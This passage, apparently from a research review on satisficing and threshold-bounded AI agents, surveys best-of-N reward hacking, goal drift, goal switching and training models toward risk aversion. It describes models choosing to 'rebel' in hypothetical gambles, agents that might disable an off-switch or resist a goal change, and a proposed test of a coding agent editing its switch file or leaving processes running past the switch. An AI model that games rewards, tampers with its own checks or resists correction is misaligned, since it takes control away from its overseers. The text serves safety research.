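2. For each one, sample some ways the response could continue and score them on every reward.
3. Give each reward that has a threshold a weight, which is zero if the response is already on course to pass.
4. Choose the next token at random, favouring those with a high weighted total and those the original model prefers.

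In tests with a threshold on humour instead of harmlessness, the method beat the best earlier one by about 10% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4.

This is a constrained agent that works in practice, at least for short responses, but it has two weaknesses. The threshold applies to an average over possible continuations, so a single response can fall below it. The 90% figure also comes from unoptimized responses, and when a method optimizes for helpfulness, the reward model may have wrongly scored more of the responses that pass, like the crash at the railway junction.

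Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They state a safety limit, then use a small set of examples to calculate a single weight for estimated harm. Existing methods can then maximize reward minus weighted harm. Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses, did best among the methods they tried that don't retrain the model, and it came close to some methods that do.

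This partly solves the problem of choosing a weight, since the designer only has to state a limit. But the system then maximizes a weighted sum, and the same weight may no longer keep harm within the limit on prompts that differ from the examples.

### When more selection makes results worse

Researchers can easily vary how hard a best-of-N system optimizes, because a larger N means more selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, performance commonly rose with N at first and then fell. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which results got worse once N exceeded 16. In that experiment, 25% of the preference labels were noisy, about the rate at which real raters disagree.

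An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are good and worth 1. One in 1,000 is an exploit, which gets the highest score but does 10 units of harm. The rest are worth nothing.

| Selection method | Chance of a good response | Chance of an exploit | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Best of 16 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.64 |
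| Best of 22 | 0.88 | 0.022 | 0.66 |
| Best of 75 | 0.93 | 0.072 | 0.20 |
| Best of 100 | 0.90 | 0.095 | −0.05 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.89 |

Best-of-N does best at about 22 draws. After that, extra draws add few good responses but keep adding exploits. The quantilizer does better because it usually doesn't choose an exploit even when one is available. But with q = 0.01, it would choose an exploit a tenth of the time and have an average value of −0.1.

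*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point a "hacking threshold" and proves, under certain assumptions, that at least one exists. This threshold, unlike θ, limits selection. In a simple simulation, the researchers' tuning method stopped exactly at the turning point. But they had written the true reward function themselves, which a designer usually can't do.

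Researchers have tried several ways to make a large N safer. One subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. Another combines several reward models, which *From Curiosity to Caution* says reduces the problem without eliminating it. That paper proposes scoring responses pessimistically.

The problem also affects robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's control system generates N candidates and a verifier scores them for safety and progress on the task. As N grew, the system increasingly chose candidates that the verifier had scored too highly. The researchers also tried a softer rule at N = 75, choosing each candidate with probability proportional to e^(β × score). They ran 60 cases ten times each, with four values of β and with ordinary best-of-N. No single β was best for both safe completion and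 avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the researchers call the improvement modest.

The softer rule still depends on how high a score is. Suppose one of the 75 candidates has a score that is one unit too high and the others are tied. The rule chooses the overrated candidate about 2% of the time at β = 0.5, 9% at β = 2, and 98% at β = 8. A random choice from the top 15 would select it about 7% of the time, however inflated its score. Random choice loses this advantage if most of the top 15 are overrated.

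### Holding a bounded target

A language model can also fail to stop when nobody is selecting among its responses. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, play simple text simulations for 100 steps. In one, the model had to keep a body's internal level near a target by choosing how much to eat, while random changes pushed the level up or down. The model earned one point for each unit eaten. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance.

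Both models mostly succeeded with one target, and waited when the level was too high. With two independent targets, they sometimes kept raising one level far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps, then began overeating and finished 227 units above the second target. In another, it finished 10,978 units above that target.

The model wasn't maximizing its points, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway optimizer. Near the end of the worst run, it ate 325 units in one step, which earned 325 points but led to a penalty of about 110,000, so a maximizer would have stopped eating. Among other explanations, they hypothesize that the model copies patterns in its own recent actions. This run fits that hypothesis well, because the amount often rose by exactly five from one meal to the next.

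In another simulation, the models divided ten units per step between two resources. Each extra unit of a resource was worth less than the one before, so an even split was best. Both models tended to put everything into one resource. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Before a penalty for imbalance, the simulation's formula gives about 254 points for that result, compared with 337 for ending with equal amounts. Telling the models to balance the two helped but didn't prevent every failure.

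Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each simulation ten times per model and chose examples to illustrate these failures. They didn't report overall rates, so we can't tell from the paper how common the failures are. Much more capable models have appeared since.

Still, the runs suggest that an agent can understand its limit, have no reason to remove it, and yet fail to keep to it during a long task. This problem is mostly missing from the theoretical arguments. When the target is easy to measure, the designer could have an ordinary program stop the agent instead of relying on the model to stop itself.

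### Changing goals when told to

The experiments closest to an agent switching goals mid-run test whether language models change goals when instructed to. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents in a stock-trading simulation first maximized profit and then had to adopt an environmental goal. An agent counted as having switched if its average departure from the profit goal was above 0.8 over the last ten steps. This yes-or-no measure was workable because agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. Models in the GPT and Gemini-2.5-Flash families reliably switched at once, but results varied considerably between families.

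*Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, found that all the agents it tested drifted further from their assigned goal after spending longer on an intermediate aim. Stating the assigned goal more strongly reduced the drift. An agent with a live switch might have a similar problem, since it could spend a long time on the primary goal before it has to change.

Switching at once doesn't show that these models would accept a change to their own goals. If a model's lasting aim is to follow its current instructions, a new instruction changes its task but not that aim. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists a change of goal because its aim is the first goal itself. The trading experiment didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent a switch it knew was coming.

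### Training models to prefer modest payments

Mallen's trial of satiation covered only two answers from Claude Opus 4.6, but researchers have done larger experiments on risk aversion.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs (2025)* showed that training can move a model's choices towards a chosen utility function. The six functions tested included two with constant absolute risk aversion, the type that Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends. Developers also need to know whether what a model learns from small gambles carries over to enormous ones.

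Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it imaginary gambles with astronomically large prizes, where the safe option stood for cooperating with people and the risky one for rebelling:

| Training method | How often the model chose to cooperate |
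|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, including some with tied options | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity directly | 39% |

Other small models gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training carries over, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. If an AI cooperated 70% of the time and its choices were independent, it would have an 83% chance of rebelling at least once in five opportunities.

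Dhoot and colleagues tried describing a character instead of training on gambles. They wrote twelve versions of a short first-person description, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of the model had the description in its prompt and acted as a teacher. A second copy, without the description, learned to respond as the teacher would to 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions. None of these questions used the format of the test. The table gives the rate of cooperation for the best description on each model:

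| Model | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% |

All four models could play the character when the description was in the prompt, but only the Gemma models learned it well through training. The figures after training are somewhat inflated, because Dhoot and colleagues picked the best of twelve descriptions using the same test. At astronomical stakes, Gemma-4-31B cooperated between 38% and 96.5% of the time, depending on how the description was worded. On all four models, descriptions of what the model is like worked better than rules for particular situations.

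The training had side effects. With its best description, Gemma-4-31B became too cautious about favourable bets, choosing correctly 61.5% of the time, down from 82%. All four models also favoured immediate rewards more strongly. This could lead an AI to give less weight to payments that arrive years later, although it might also give less weight to long-term power.

The character training seems to have made a model more cautious with its own resources while leaving its choices with a user's money mostly unchanged, as Forethought's proposal requires. In Gemma-4-31B, risk-averse choices rose from 23% to 81% when the model was allocating its own computing time, but only from 21% to 26% when it was allocating a user's money. One of Zhang and colleagues' methods raised the figure for a user's money to 81% in the same model, so it may have taught a more general caution.

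In all these tests, the models chose between imaginary gambles. They had no real chance to take control, and a model that answers cautiously might not act cautiously if it had one. The experiments also trained the models to follow a smooth curve of diminishing returns, so they don't show whether a model would stop at a sharp threshold.

### What remains untested

No published experiment appears to have given a capable agent a working switch and left it free to modify itself, so the claim that such an agent would disable its switch still depends on theory. Armstrong's claim that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximizer also depends on theory, because none of these experiments let an agent with a threshold choose its successor.

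Researchers could test a modest version of this design with a coding agent. The agent would work on a program until its estimated chance of passing a hidden set of tests reached 0.95, then switch to using as little computing time as possible. The switching rule would be in a file the agent could edit. The researchers could record whether the agent changed the file, put off updating its estimate until it had done extra work, or started another process that would continue after the switch.

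Researchers would have to train the agent to care about passing the tests, since one that only follows instructions may have no reason to resist. They would also need to run it many times, including on some long tasks, to tell deliberate tampering from the kind of drift Pihlakas and Kuriakose saw.
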